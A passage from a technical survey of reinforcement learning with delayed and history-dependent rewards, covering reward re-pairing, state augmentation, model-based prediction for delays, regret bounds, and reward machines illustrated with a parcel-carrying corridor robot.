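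$$V_d^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+d} R_{t+1}\right] = \gamma^d\, V^\pi,$$

where $V^\pi$ is the policy's expected return without the delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $d = 3$, the factor is 0.729 for every policy, so the best one stays the best. Pay that was already on its way when the agent started adds the same amount to every return, so it changes nothing either.

*Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) states the general idea that an agent may collect a cost at a different step from the one that caused it, provided that the discounting is right. The discounting matters when some actions are rewarded sooner than others. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1.2 that arrives three steps late is worth 0.87, less than a reward of 1 that arrives at once. If the delay is just a result of how rewards are recorded,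 each reward should be discounted as if it arrived at the step that earned it, and 1.2 is better. If the designers really prefer early rewards, the discount for the delay should stay.

The delay itself harms learning, because Q-learning credits a reward to the step on which it arrives. This happens even when the corridor robot's state records whether it holds a parcel, which removes the effect of missing memory. With $d = 3$, a robot that delivers at cell 5 and turns back receives the reward when it reaches cell 2. Q-learning then credits the move left from cell 3 rather than the delivery.

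A robot that explores at random may receive the reward for a delivery in any of several cells. Two moves after the delivery, it is at cell 5 half the time, because it has either bumped into the end wall twice or stepped away and back, and at cells 3 and 4 a quarter of the time each. The reward arrives on its next move. Averaged over all visits, an empty robot receives about 0.063 per move at cells 3 and 5 and 0.042 at cell 4, whichever way it moves. By these averages, the best plan is to push against the wall at cell 5 forever. Q-learning therefore settles on a policy that delivers at most one parcel, even though the state contains everything that determines which moves earn a reward.

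The training system can correct for the delay by pairing each reward with the step that produced it. It keeps the last $d$ steps in a buffer. When a reward arrives, it attaches the reward to the step $d$ places back and only then updates the table. The agent still acts at every step, and the table receives the same records as it would without a delay, but $d$ steps later. The convergence theorem of Watkins and Dayan then applies again.

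The value of $d$ has to be exact. If the system looks back only two steps when the delay is three, it credits the robot's first move after each delivery. Moves from cell 5 then seem to earn 0.125 each, and the robot again stays at the wall. If the system looks back four steps, it credits the move from cell 3 to cell 4 with a parcel, which then seems to earn 0.5. The robot therefore shuttles between cells 3 and 4 and never delivers. A test of lagged steps can suggest a value for $d$, but a label on each reward is safer.

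### Pay outstanding when an episode ends

When an episode ends, the rewards for the last $d$ steps have not yet arrived. Suppose the robot starts at cell 1 with a parcel and an episode lasts 14 steps. It can deliver on steps 4 and 12, and with $d = 3$ the rewards are due on steps 7 and 15. If the training system discards the second reward, a robot that can track the time step has no incentive to make the second delivery. If the system carries that reward into the next episode, it reinforces moves that had nothing to do with the delivery.

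The system should instead wait for the outstanding reward, match it to the steps that earned it, and only then train on those steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* similarly measures performance by all the reward that the agent's actions have generated, including reward the agent has not yet received.

When the missing rewards cannot be recovered, leaving the last $d$ steps out of the training data is usually better than recording zeros for them. The exception is when the agent caused the episode to end, for example by crashing, because the omitted steps would be the ones that led to the ending.

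### Late actions and observations

An agent whose observations or actions are delayed has a harder problem, because it must choose an action without knowing the state in which that action will take effect. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports that a car's hydraulic brakes usually need more than 0.4 seconds to produce the desired deceleration. For a controller that makes ten decisions a second, that is a delay of more than four steps.

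Delays of this size can make standard methods fail. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added delays to four simulated robots and trained several common algorithms on them, including one with a recurrent network. The algorithms lost much of their performance with a delay of one step and failed almost completely with delays of more than four steps.

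The classic remedy is state augmentation. If observations arrive $d$ steps late, the agent acts on the last observed state and every action since:

$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\, a_{t-d},\, \dots,\, a_{t-1}).$$

If a corridor robot was last observed in cell 2 and has since moved right twice, it must now be in cell 4. If its wheels sometimes slip, the same information gives a probability for each cell. Observations from before the last observed state, $s_{t-d}$, add no information about where the robot is now, because the transitions are Markov.

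Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht showed that adding the actions taken since the last observation to the state turns a problem with a constant delay into an ordinary MDP that differs only in the size of its state space. When actions take effect late, the same construction adds the actions still waiting to take effect. Chen and colleagues prove the equivalence for this case by showing that any policy produces the same process of states and rewards in the delayed task as in the augmented one.

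The augmented problem also needs a reward. One choice is the expected reward of the current state, averaged over the possible states because the agent cannot observe the current one. According to Nath and colleagues, this calculation takes on the order of $d\,|\mathcal{S}|^2$ operations, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. Using the reward for the old state that the agent has just observed takes less computation. It multiplies every policy's return by the same factor $\gamma^d$, so the best policy is unchanged. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* likewise assumes that each reward arrives together with its delayed state. A reward that arrived sooner would provide some information about the current state that the augmented state does not include.

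The main drawback is the number of augmented states, which is $|\mathcal{S}| \times |\mathcal{A}|^d$ with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions. For 100 states and 4 actions, that is 102,400 when $d = 5$ and about 105 million when $d = 10$. In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021) prove that policy iteration, a standard planning method, can need a number of rounds proportional to the number of augmented states.

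A neural network doesn't need a table. Nath and colleagues point out that its input grows only in proportion to the delay, so the example with $d = 5$ needs 100 inputs for the state and 20 for the actions. But the network still has to learn what each sequence of actions does. *Reinforcement Learning in Time-delay System* (Zhan, 2026) reports that on a simulated one-legged hopper, Soft Actor-Critic with augmented states had a normalised score of 1.02 with a delay of 5 steps, 0.13 with 25 steps and 0.04 with 50.

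### Predicting the state in which an action will take effect

Derman and colleagues argue that when actions take effect $d$ steps late, an agent can avoid augmentation and still earn as much reward as possible. It can do this with a policy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps since the start. Such a policy may choose different actions in the same state at different times.

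Their proof shows that a policy of this kind can match how often any other policy chooses each action after each observed state. But the reward depends on the state in which the action takes effect, so matching those frequencies is not always enough. Take a task with a one-step delay. From a fixed start, it moves to $A$ or $B$ with equal probability. With probability 0.8, it then moves from $A$ to $C$ or from $B$ to $D$; otherwise, it moves from $A$ to $D$ or from $B$ to $C$. The action chosen at $A$ or $B$ takes effect in the next state, where it earns 1 if it is action 0 in $C$ or action 1 in $D$. That action also determines the last state, where the action chosen at $C$ or $D$ takes effect and earns 1 if it repeats the earlier action.

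An agent that remembers its pending action averages $0.8 + 1 = 1.8$. An agent that knows only the state and the step number has to guess the pending action from $C$ or $D$, and can average at most 1.6. The step number is therefore not a full substitute for the list of pending actions.

The algorithm that Derman and colleagues built, Delayed-Q, does use that list. It works in two stages:

- A learned model predicts the next state from a state and an action. Starting from the current state, the agent applies the model once for each pending action, which gives a guess at the state $d$ steps ahead.
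- The agent picks the best action for that predicted state, using an ordinary Q-function with no past actions in its input.

For training, the algorithm shifts its records to pair each action with the state in which it took effect. The same shift corrects for a delayed reward.

Derman and colleagues compared Delayed-Q with ordinary Q-learning and with Q-learning on augmented states, using mazes, two balancing and swinging tasks, and eight Atari games, with delays of up to 25 steps. Delayed-Q did best in 39 of 42 experiments. In the maze, ordinary Q-learning failed in every run with a delay. The number of training episodes needed there grew exponentially with the delay for the augmented version, but only linearly for Delayed-Q. The augmented version also ran out of memory when the delay exceeded 15 steps. An agent trained with a delay of 10 steps also worked with delays from 5 to 15.

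The Atari results are weaker evidence than the rest because the game simulator supplied the predictions. With learned models, errors build up from step to step, and Derman and colleagues estimate that a better model could raise rewards in a noisy balancing task by 20–30%. A single predicted state can also mislead. If an object is about to drift far left or far right, the average prediction puts it in the middle, where it will almost certainly not be.

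Chen and colleagues handle this uncertainty by training several networks and using them to simulate many possible futures. Because the effect of the delay is already known, their method learns only how the environment responds to actions, so the same model can be used for systems with different delays. However, the method assumes that the agent knows the reward function.

Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, alongside a critic that is used only during training. By the time the critic is trained, the late observations have arrived, so Wang and colleagues align the records in time and train it on the true states. The actor uses the late observation and recent actions. The method's advantage over standard Soft Actor-Critic grew with the delay.

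Zhan describes two further methods, AD-RL and VDPO. AD-RL learns values for a shorter delay, which has fewer augmented states, and uses them to train the policy for the full delay. This causes no loss when transitions are deterministic, but when they are random, the loss can grow with the gap between the two delays. VDPO trains a policy without delay and then trains a delayed policy to imitate it. With a 5-step delay, VDPO reached a target return on all nine simulated robots within a million steps, AD-RL on seven, and plain augmentation on three. VDPO needs an undelayed copy of the environment, which a simulator can provide but a physical robot cannot. With a 50-step delay, none of the six methods compared scored above 0.12 on a simulated humanoid.

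Some of the loss is beyond any method. Nath and colleagues showed this for a short delay in their two-state task, and Derman and colleagues give a formula for any delay in a similar one. If the state switches with probability $p$ at each step and the agent earns 1 for an action that matches it, the best average reward per step is

$$\tfrac12\left[1 + (2p-1)^d\right].$$

For $p = 0.9$, the best achievable return falls from 1 without delay to 0.66 at $d = 5$ and 0.50 at $d = 25$, which is no better than guessing. A low return in a noisy task with a long delay may therefore be the best possible.

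### Random delays

When the delay varies, the agent has to track both the content and the age of its latest observation. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht's reduction also covers random delays. Nath and colleagues object that it requires observations to arrive in order and allows the total delay only to grow during an episode, conditions that few real networks meet. Their method uses the most recent known state and a list of every action taken since then, padded to a fixed length.

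When states arrive out of order, a method must either use them in order or act on the newest one. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the agent receives state 1 at time 3, state 3 at time 4 and state 2 at time 5. Their model uses states strictly in order, so at time 4 the agent still acts on state 1 although it has already received state 3. This makes the problem simpler, but the agent sometimes acts on older information than it needs to.

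Many methods avoid the difficulty of random delays by holding every action back until the longest possible delay has passed. This makes the delay constant, so all the remedies for constant delays apply. However, a system with a typical delay of 2 steps and a rare maximum of 20 then always behaves as if the delay were 20.

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) describes an agent that prepares for several possible delays at once. The agent sends a table of actions, rather than a single action, to a buffer next to the machine. If the message takes three steps to arrive, the buffer uses the third row. The first entry in that row is the action for the current step, and the later entries are for the following steps in case no newer message arrives.

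To fill in a row, the agent must guess which of its earlier actions will take effect in the meantime. The ACDA algorithm assumes that earlier messages take as long as the current one. This works well when a network has long quiet and busy spells, but poorly when the delay changes suddenly.

Wikman and colleagues tested ACDA on five simulated robots with three patterns of random delay. They added 5% noise to the actions because, in theory, a delay does no harm when the agent can predict everything. ACDA had the best return in 14 of the 15 combinations of robot and delay pattern. On the humanoid with one pattern of quiet and busy spells, it scored 4,609, while BPQL, a leading method that assumed the worst-case delay, scored 585. ACDA lost only on a four-legged robot with the most erratic delays, the pattern that fits its guess least well. The scores are each algorithm's best during training,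 so they don't show how reliably it reaches that level. ACDA also needs time stamps on its messages and a buffer at the machine, which an engineer may not be able to install.

### How much late feedback slows learning

Rewards can also arrive after random delays even when the agent observes states and acts without delay. If each reward is labeled with the step that earned it, the agent can still match rewards to steps, but it has to keep acting before some of them arrive. The labels must be trustworthy, since researchers have shown that deliberately mistimed rewards can ruin deep Q-learning.

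Theorists use regret to measure the harm from missing evidence. Regret is the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with following the best policy from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

*Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2021) studies optimistic algorithms, which assume the best about whatever they have not tried enough. Feedback on each episode arrives some time after it ends, and the algorithms can update as soon as feedback arrives or wait and update in batches. Either way, the delay adds to the regret a separate term that depends on the expected delay, the length of an episode and the numbers of states and actions.

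Whether the regret added by delay keeps growing depends on how the losses are generated. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) compares two cases for bandits, which are tasks with a single state. If each action's losses come from a fixed distribution, the added regret is about the number of actions times the largest number of observations missing at once. With 10 actions and at most 50 missing observations, that is on the order of 500, however long the agent runs. If an adversary chooses the losses, the added regret keeps growing, with the square root of the total delay.

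Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, prove a similar result for tasks with many states. An adversary fixes the losses and delays of $K$ episodes in advance. Each episode has $H$ steps, and $D$ is the sum of all the delays, counted in episodes. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

$$H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK} + H^3\sqrt{D},$$

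apart from logarithms and terms that grow with neither $K$ nor $D$. No algorithm can do better than order $H\sqrt{SAK} + H\sqrt{D}$, so the bound is as good as possible except in its dependence on episode length. If every episode's losses arrive 10 episodes late, then $D = 10K$, and four times as many episodes halve the average loss per episode.

Earlier regret bounds grew with the number of states $S$ rather than $\sqrt{S}$, a factor of 10 for 100 states. Kulkarni and colleagues removed this extra factor by adding a delay of their own. To estimate Q-values, their algorithm needs the inverse of the probability that a policy visits a given state-action pair. It estimates this by counting how many later episodes pass before one visits the pair again. Because the policy has changed by then, the algorithm rejects some of these episodes at random so that the rest resemble episodes from the old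 policy. If the old policy visits the pair with probability 0.1, this takes 20 episodes on average, and half the count estimates $1/0.1$. The policy keeps improving during the count, and the wait does not change the order of the regret.

The result assumes that the agent sees its states and actions immediately and that only the losses are delayed. Losses due after the last episode never arrive. Kulkarni and colleagues leave delayed state observations in this setting to future work.

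### Rewards without a label

Re-pairing is impossible if nobody knows which step earned a reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* covers a case where the agent has some of this information. Each action's reward arrives in pieces, as in the advertising example, but the agent sees a separate running total for each state, such as each category of product.

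The paper's algorithm, DUCRL2, divides time into epochs and keeps to one action per state throughout each epoch. An epoch ends when the agent has taken some action in some state as often during the epoch as in all earlier epochs together. Almost all the reward recorded for a state during an epoch therefore comes from a single action. The recorded total is wrong only because it includes reward left over from earlier epochs and misses reward that arrives after the epoch ends. If each of these amounts is at most $d$, the error per epoch is at most $d$, and its effect on the average reward shrinks as the epochs get longer.

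After $T$ steps, the regret is at most of order

$$LS\sqrt{AT} + d\,(SA)^3,$$

apart from logarithms, where $L$ is the longest average time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest route. The delay therefore adds a term that barely grows with time. That term can be huge, however. For 10 states, 4 actions and $d = 5$, the full formula allows a regret larger than the total possible reward for more than 400 million steps. Real learning may be much faster, but the theorem does not promise it.

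The algorithm also needs a value for $d$. Setting it too high only loosens the bound, but setting it too low invalidates the proof. No value is valid if a reward arrives in one piece after a random wait with no upper limit, because the wait can exceed any $d$. The proof also fails if the agent sees only one total for all states, because that total combines pieces of reward from many different actions.

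### Rewards summed over an interval

A summed reward is easier to split into rewards for individual steps when the agent knows which steps the sum covers. If an interval's reward is a plain sum of Markov rewards, it gives a linear equation in those rewards. For example, if an interval with action $x$ twice and action $y$ once has a total reward of 7, and an interval with each action once has a total of 5, then the reward is 2 for $x$ and 3 for $y$. If the rewards are noisy, the agent needs many such equations and a regression. A separate group of methods learns how to divide totals that are not plain sums.

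One might expect more frequent sums to speed up learning considerably. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and finds that the regret bounds hardly depend on $m$ when the agent sees each segment's sum. The result is very different if the agent sees only a yes-or-no verdict on each segment. The bounds then contain the factor

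$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. With $H = 20$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the factor is about 22,000 for one verdict per episode and 7.4 for five. A likely reason is that a long segment's total is often so high or so low that the verdict is a foregone conclusion. An engineer who can collect only verdicts should therefore ask for them often, while one who has sums gains little from doing so.

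*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds the same contrast for tasks whose states are described by features instead of a table. Its bound for verdicts is lowest when all segments have the same length, though this may be due to the proof method rather than the problem.

An agent can also learn from a single total per episode without splitting it into rewards for each step. As with Han and colleagues' interval totals, if the data come from one policy, the rewards earned before a state add the same amount on average to the total for every action there. *Improved Regret in Adversarial MDPs via Model-Free Self-Normalized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this to compare actions in adversarial tasks, but the regret grows by an extra factor of $H$.

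### Choosing a correction

| Kind of delay | Fix | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward late by a fixed $d$ steps | Pair it with the step that earned it | A buffer of $d$ steps, and updates $d$ steps late | High Q-values for actions just before or after the ones that earn reward |
| Action or observation late by a fixed $d$ steps | Add the last $d$ actions to the state | Up to $\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert^d$ times as many states | Learning slows sharply or memory runs out as $d$ grows |
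| The same, with a long delay | Predict the state in which the action will take effect | A model whose errors build up over $d$ steps | Predicted states drift away from the ones later observed |
| Action or observation late by a random amount | Hold actions back to the longest delay, or send actions for several possible delays | Slow reactions, or time stamps and a buffer at the machine | Returns drop when the delay jumps or exceeds the assumed maximum |
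| Reward late by a random amount, with a label | Match by label and update on arrival | Extra regret that depends on the delay | The backlog of missing rewards keeps growing |
| Reward in pieces, with one total per state | Keep to one action per state for long epochs | Slow changes of policy, and a known limit on the spillover | Estimates for an action depend on which action came before it |
| One sum per interval | Regression on the steps in each interval | Many varied intervals | The same steps in a different order give different sums |

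## Adding memory of past events to the state

A list of the last few actions corrects for a fixed delay, but it is not enough to determine whether the corridor robot holds a parcel, because the robot may have left cell 1 any number of steps ago. When the reward depends on past events, the state needs a short record of those events instead, updated at every step. If the record contains everything in the past that affects the reward, the reward is Markov again.

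### Turning a formula about the past into a memory

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove defined the non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP) in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). An NMRDP has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP, but the reward at step $n$ is a function $R(s_0, \dots, s_n)$ of every state so far. Listing a reward for each history is impossible because there are infinitely many, so they use a finite list of logical formulas about the past, each with a value. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the values of the formulas that are true of its history.

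Besides "and", "or" and "not", the formulas use four operators:

- "previously $\varphi$" is true if $\varphi$ was true one step ago;
- "once $\varphi$" is true if $\varphi$ is true now or was true at any earlier step;
- "always $\varphi$" is true if $\varphi$ has been true at every step so far;
- "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" is true if $\psi$ was true at some step, possibly the current one, and $\varphi$ has been true at every step after it.

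In the corridor, the robot holds a parcel exactly when the formula $c$, "not at cell 5, since at cell 1", is true. The robot receives the delivery reward of 1 when "at cell 5, and previously $c$" is true.

Checking $c$ directly would mean searching back through the whole history. Bacchus and colleagues avoid the search by splitting each operator into a part about the present and a part about the previous step. For example, "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" is true now if $\psi$ is true now, or if $\varphi$ is true now and "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" was true one step ago. For the parcel, this gives

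$$c_t = (\text{at cell 1}) \ \text{or} \ \big[(\text{not at cell 5}) \ \text{and} \ c_{t-1}\big].$$

One remembered bit is therefore enough. The bit and its update rule form an automaton with two states, "carrying" and "empty". Visiting cell 1 puts the automaton in "carrying", and visiting cell 5 puts it in "empty".

The same method works for any formula of this kind. The current state and the parts of the formula that were true one step ago determine which parts are true now. If $k$ parts refer to the past, an automaton with at most $2^k$ states can track them all.

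A much smaller automaton is often enough. Suppose a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee within ten steps of a request. Remembering whether there was a request at each of the last ten steps takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. But only the latest request matters, so a counter with 11 values can replace those states. Bacchus and colleagues note that finding a good record by hand takes "considerable cleverness", and they wrote an algorithm that constructs one automatically.

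### Reward machines and the product

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) lets the designer write the reward as an automaton from the start. A reward machine has a finite set of machine states and a list of events. After each step, a labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ identifies which events have just occurred. A transition rule $\delta_u$ then gives the next machine state, and a reward rule $\delta_r$ gives the reward.

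In one example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The reward machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to a "coffee" state when the robot reaches a coffee machine. Reaching the office in the "coffee" state ends the task with a reward of 1, while breaking a decoration in either state ends it with a reward of 0.

To train an agent, the engineer pairs each environment state $s$ with a machine state $u$. The set of pairs is the product of the MDP and the machine. When an action $a$ takes the environment from $s$ to $s'$, the pair $(s,u)$ becomes $(s',u')$, where

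$$u' = \delta_u\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big).$$

The probability of this change is still $p(s' \mid s,a)$, because the machine adds no randomness. The reward depends only on $u$ and the step just taken. The next pair and the reward therefore depend only on the current pair and the action, so the product is an ordinary MDP with a Markov reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that every policy earns the same return in the product as in the original task.

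Adding the machine state to the environment state restores the guarantees. Some optimal policy depends only on the current pair of environment state and machine state. Q-learning converges to the true optimal Q-values under the conditions of Watkins and Dayan, although the agent now has to try every action in every pair. Old data are safe to reuse because the expected reward for a pair and an action is the same whichever policy collected them. All of this requires the agent to see the machine state, and giving only the reward code access to it doesn't help the agent.

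A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached some state. If episodes have a maximum length, the count has a maximum too, so a reward machine can represent this reward, but longer episodes require more machine states.

### The corridor with a parcel bit

Five cells and two machine states make ten pairs. The robot can reach only eight of them, because it always has a parcel at cell 1 and never has one after arriving at cell 5.

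Without the parcel bit, Q-learning assigned a single value, 1.32, to moving right from cell 4, and learned to step back and forth between cells 4 and 5. With the bit, the Q-table has separate entries for a loaded and an empty robot. The optimal Q-values in cell 4 at $\gamma = 0.9$ are as follows.

| Robot in cell 4 | Move right | Move left |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying | 1.76 | 1.42 |
| Empty | 0.76 | 0.93 |

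An empty robot now does better by going left, towards the next parcel. Stepping between cells 4 and 5 earns no reward, because the machine stays in "empty" until the robot returns to cell 1. The 0.76 for an empty robot that moves right comes entirely from later deliveries, which the detour delays by two steps. Under the best policy, the robot walks the whole corridor and delivers every eight steps, four times as often as under the best policy that uses only the cell number.

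### Reusing each step for every machine state

The product has more states to learn about, and Q-learning treats each of them as new. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce this cost with a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). Suppose an empty robot moves right from cell 4 and earns nothing. The machine's rules imply that a loaded robot would have earned 1 for the same move, so the training system can update both entries. In general, after one real step from $s$ to $s'$, CRM updates the table for every machine state $\bar{u}$, moving $Q(s,\bar{u},a)$ towards

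$$\delta_r(\bar{u})(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_b Q(s',\bar{u}',b),$$

where $\bar{u}'$ is the machine state that would have followed $\bar{u}$.

Tabular CRM still converges to an optimal policy, because the invented experiences have the right probabilities as long as the environment's transitions do not depend on the machine state. That independence is worth checking in practice. If a heavy parcel made the robot's wheels slip more often, steps taken without it would be poor evidence about how the robot moves when carrying it. The environment state would then have to include whether the robot is carrying the parcel.

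CRM learned faster than ordinary learning on the product in grid worlds and in a simulation with moving balls. The difference was clearest in HalfCheetah, where the simulated runner had to run back and forth between two points as often as it could in 1,000 steps. It earned a reward of 1,000 per lap, minus a small penalty for effort. Over 20 runs, CRM completed 9 laps on average by the end of training. Ordinary learning on the product did no better than a random policy even after 30 million steps, because it almost never completed a lap by chance. Restoring the Markov property was therefore not enough to make the task learnable, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover the neural networks used here.

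A hierarchical method from the same paper, HRM, completed about 6 laps. It trains a separate policy for each change of machine state and rewards it for causing that change as soon as possible. Under HRM, the runner therefore reached each end at full speed, overshot, and lost time turning round, whereas under CRM it learned to brake. A second task was a single run through a series of points to a distant goal, with no reason to brake. HRM reached the goal in under 90 steps, while CRM took 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable.

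The extra updates take computing time. In a Minecraft-like world with ten tasks, a run took 1.3 minutes with ordinary Q-learning and 49 minutes with CRM. The added time is worthwhile when the agent learns on a physical robot, where experience is hard to collect, but less so in a fast simulator.

### How many steps learning takes

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* applies a similar idea to R-Max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment. R-Max assumes the highest possible reward for any action it has not yet tried a set number of times, which leads it to try every action. When R-Max runs on the product of the environment and the machine, it must learn the effects of each action separately for every machine state. The modified version, QR-Max, learns the environment's transitions once for all machine states and learns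 the machine's transitions separately.

For a grid with 225 cells, 4 actions and a machine with 10 states, R-Max needs $225 \times 10 \times 4 \times 39 = 351{,}000$ observations if each action must be tried 39 times, the number used in the experiments. QR-Max needs $225 \times 4 \times 39 = 35{,}100$ for the environment and at most $225 \times 10 = 2{,}250$ for the machine, because a rule without randomness needs only one observation. The paper proves that, with high probability, QR-Max acts near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps.

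The experiments used three office-like grids and counted the steps until a statistical test could no longer distinguish the learned policy's returns from the best possible. QR-Max is given the machine's state but not its rules, and a second version is given both. QRM, an earlier method, is identical to CRM when the values are stored in a table.

| Task | QR-Max | QR-Max with the rules | R-Max | QRM |
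|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a letter and a coffee | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| Office with fragile ornaments | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| Two coffee machines of different quality | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

QR-Max needed 3 to 11 times fewer steps than R-Max, and the version with the rules needed 12 to 87 times fewer. These figures are averages of ten runs on small grids, so they are weak evidence about large tasks. The last row shows that an agent that knows the reward machine still has to explore. QRM kept going to the nearer coffee machine, which gave a reward of 1, for millions of steps, although the other gave 1,000.

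Regret, the reward lost during learning, is harder to bound. *Open Problem*, a short paper on order-optimal regret for non-Markovian rewards, describes finding efficient algorithms with provable regret bounds as an open problem even when the transition probabilities are known. Part of the problem has been solved, though. The QR-Max paper cites regret bounds by Bourel and colleagues (2023) for tasks with a known reward machine, and later bounds for machines with random transitions.

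Without such knowledge, no algorithm can do well on every task. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two actions each, and exactly one of the $2^{20}$ possible sequences earns a reward. Any agent then needs about half a million episodes on average to find it. A machine with 22 states can describe this reward, so knowing that the machine is small does not help. Useful bounds for unknown machines must assume something about how easily the agent can find the rewarding events.

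### Learning an unknown machine

Often the reward comes from a customer or old code, and nobody can write down the machine. Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, from 1987, learns an automaton through two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner requests the output for a particular sequence of events. In an equivalence query, it proposes an automaton and learns whether it is correct or, if not, receives a sequence on which it fails. L\* finds the smallest correct automaton in a polynomial number of queries, but it requires a teacher who answers them. A reinforcement learning agent has to find the answers by acting, and finding a counterexample can take a long time, as in the locked sequence above.

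*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the agent knows the transition probabilities but not the reward. In one task, the agent earns 10 for obtaining a treasure map, 70 for then hiring a guide, 95 for reaching the treasure and 180 for selling it. To answer a membership query from the L\* algorithm, the agent plans the behaviour that will produce the required events in the fewest expected steps, and repeats this behaviour until it succeeds. Once L\* proposes a reward machine, the agent follows the best policy for the product of the environment and the machine. If it receives a reward that differs from the machine's prediction, it returns to learning.

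An expert also supplies an average reward that the system should be able to reach. If the proposed machine predicts a lower average, the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Rens and colleagues prove that if the expert's average is achievable, the agent eventually learns a machine that predicts at least that average. Following that machine's best policy either yields the predicted average or reveals an error in the machine. But the agent may never discover a better route that its policy doesn't take, so if the expert's average is low, much of the reward can remain unlearned.

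On three small tasks, the method needed about 835, 850 and 6,060 membership queries and clearly outperformed a deep Q-network. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the network did not know the transition probabilities and received only the number of times each observation had occurred, not the order.

Gaon and Brafman dropped the assumption of known transitions. They combined Q-learning and R-Max with L\* and with EDSM, which builds a tree of all recorded histories and merges branches that seem equivalent. They proved that the L\* versions converge to an optimal policy if some finite automaton describes the reward and the agent keeps exploring.

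In their simplest task, the agent only presses buttons and is rewarded for certain three- and five-step patterns. One pattern is pressing button 1 four times in a row and then button 3. An agent without memory settles on one button and gets no reward, while L\* learned the pattern well. On a grid where each action worked only 60% of the time, L\* often failed. To answer a query about a ten-step history, the agent has to reproduce it, which succeeds with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about once in 165 attempts. After a fixed number of failures, the program recorded the history as unrewarded, whether or not that was true. EDSM does not need to reproduce histories and did better on a task that rewarded picking fruit after cleaning up all the stains. EDSM with R-Max came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps, compared with 2 million for an agent that had the correct automaton from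 the start.

Noisy rewards are also a problem for a learner designed for fixed amounts, which will treat two deliveries as different events if one gives a reward of 0.98 and the other 1.03. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* explains that either no machine fits the data or the learned machine becomes huge because it fits the noise. A stochastic reward machine avoids this by giving each transition a probability distribution of rewards. Two such machines with the same average reward after every sequence of events have the same optimal policy, so the learner only has to estimate the averages correctly.

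To do that, it needs a bound $\epsilon$ on the noise, such as a sensor's stated tolerance, and it accepts a machine if every recorded reward lies within $\epsilon$ of the predicted average. The method also needs to be able to tell different averages apart, which excludes, for example, a task where one event gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives a reward between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a single average of 0.5 would fit both events, although their true averages are 0.15 and 0.5.

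*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) shows that data from a fixed policy may never distinguish two models of the memory, even if the policy visits every memory state. In the corridor, for example, suppose one candidate machine gives a reward for every arrival at cell 5, and the other only for arrivals with a parcel. A robot that always walks the whole corridor passes through cell 4 both with and without a parcel, but it never turns right there without one, so both machines predict its rewards perfectly, however long the log.

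Murjani and Patel give an algorithm that searches the product of two candidate models for a reachable pair of states and an action for which the models' predictions differ. If it finds such a case, it returns it as the experiment to run. In the corridor, this would be a step right from cell 4 without a parcel. The algorithm's results matched a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models tested, and it took under five seconds on a product of a million states. It needs two candidates to compare, so it cannot identify a third that nobody has proposed.

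A recurrent neural network learns what to remember, without a list of events or candidate machines. It keeps a vector of numbers and, after each step, computes a new vector from the old one and the latest observation. The reward remains non-Markov to the extent that the vector omits relevant history, and an engineer cannot tell what is missing by inspecting the vector. Allchin's recurrent network predicted the hidden state perfectly, but it was trained on that state directly. Learning from rewards alone is harder and can stall at the start, as in the exclusive-or task with one bit of memory. A recurrent network is a sensible choice when the relevant events are unknown or hard to name. When an engineer can name them, one explicit bit takes less computation and is easier to check.

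### Mislabelled events and the wrong memory

Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the event detectors work perfectly, which they call unrealistic for many real problems. The effect of a detection error depends on what supplies the reward.

If a customer pays for real deliveries and the detector only updates the agent's memory, then after a missed pickup the memory stays at "empty" even though the robot holds a parcel. Moving right from cell 4 with the memory at "empty" then sometimes earns a reward of 1, depending on what happened at cell 1. The reward is again non-Markovian in the state the agent sees, which creates a learning problem.

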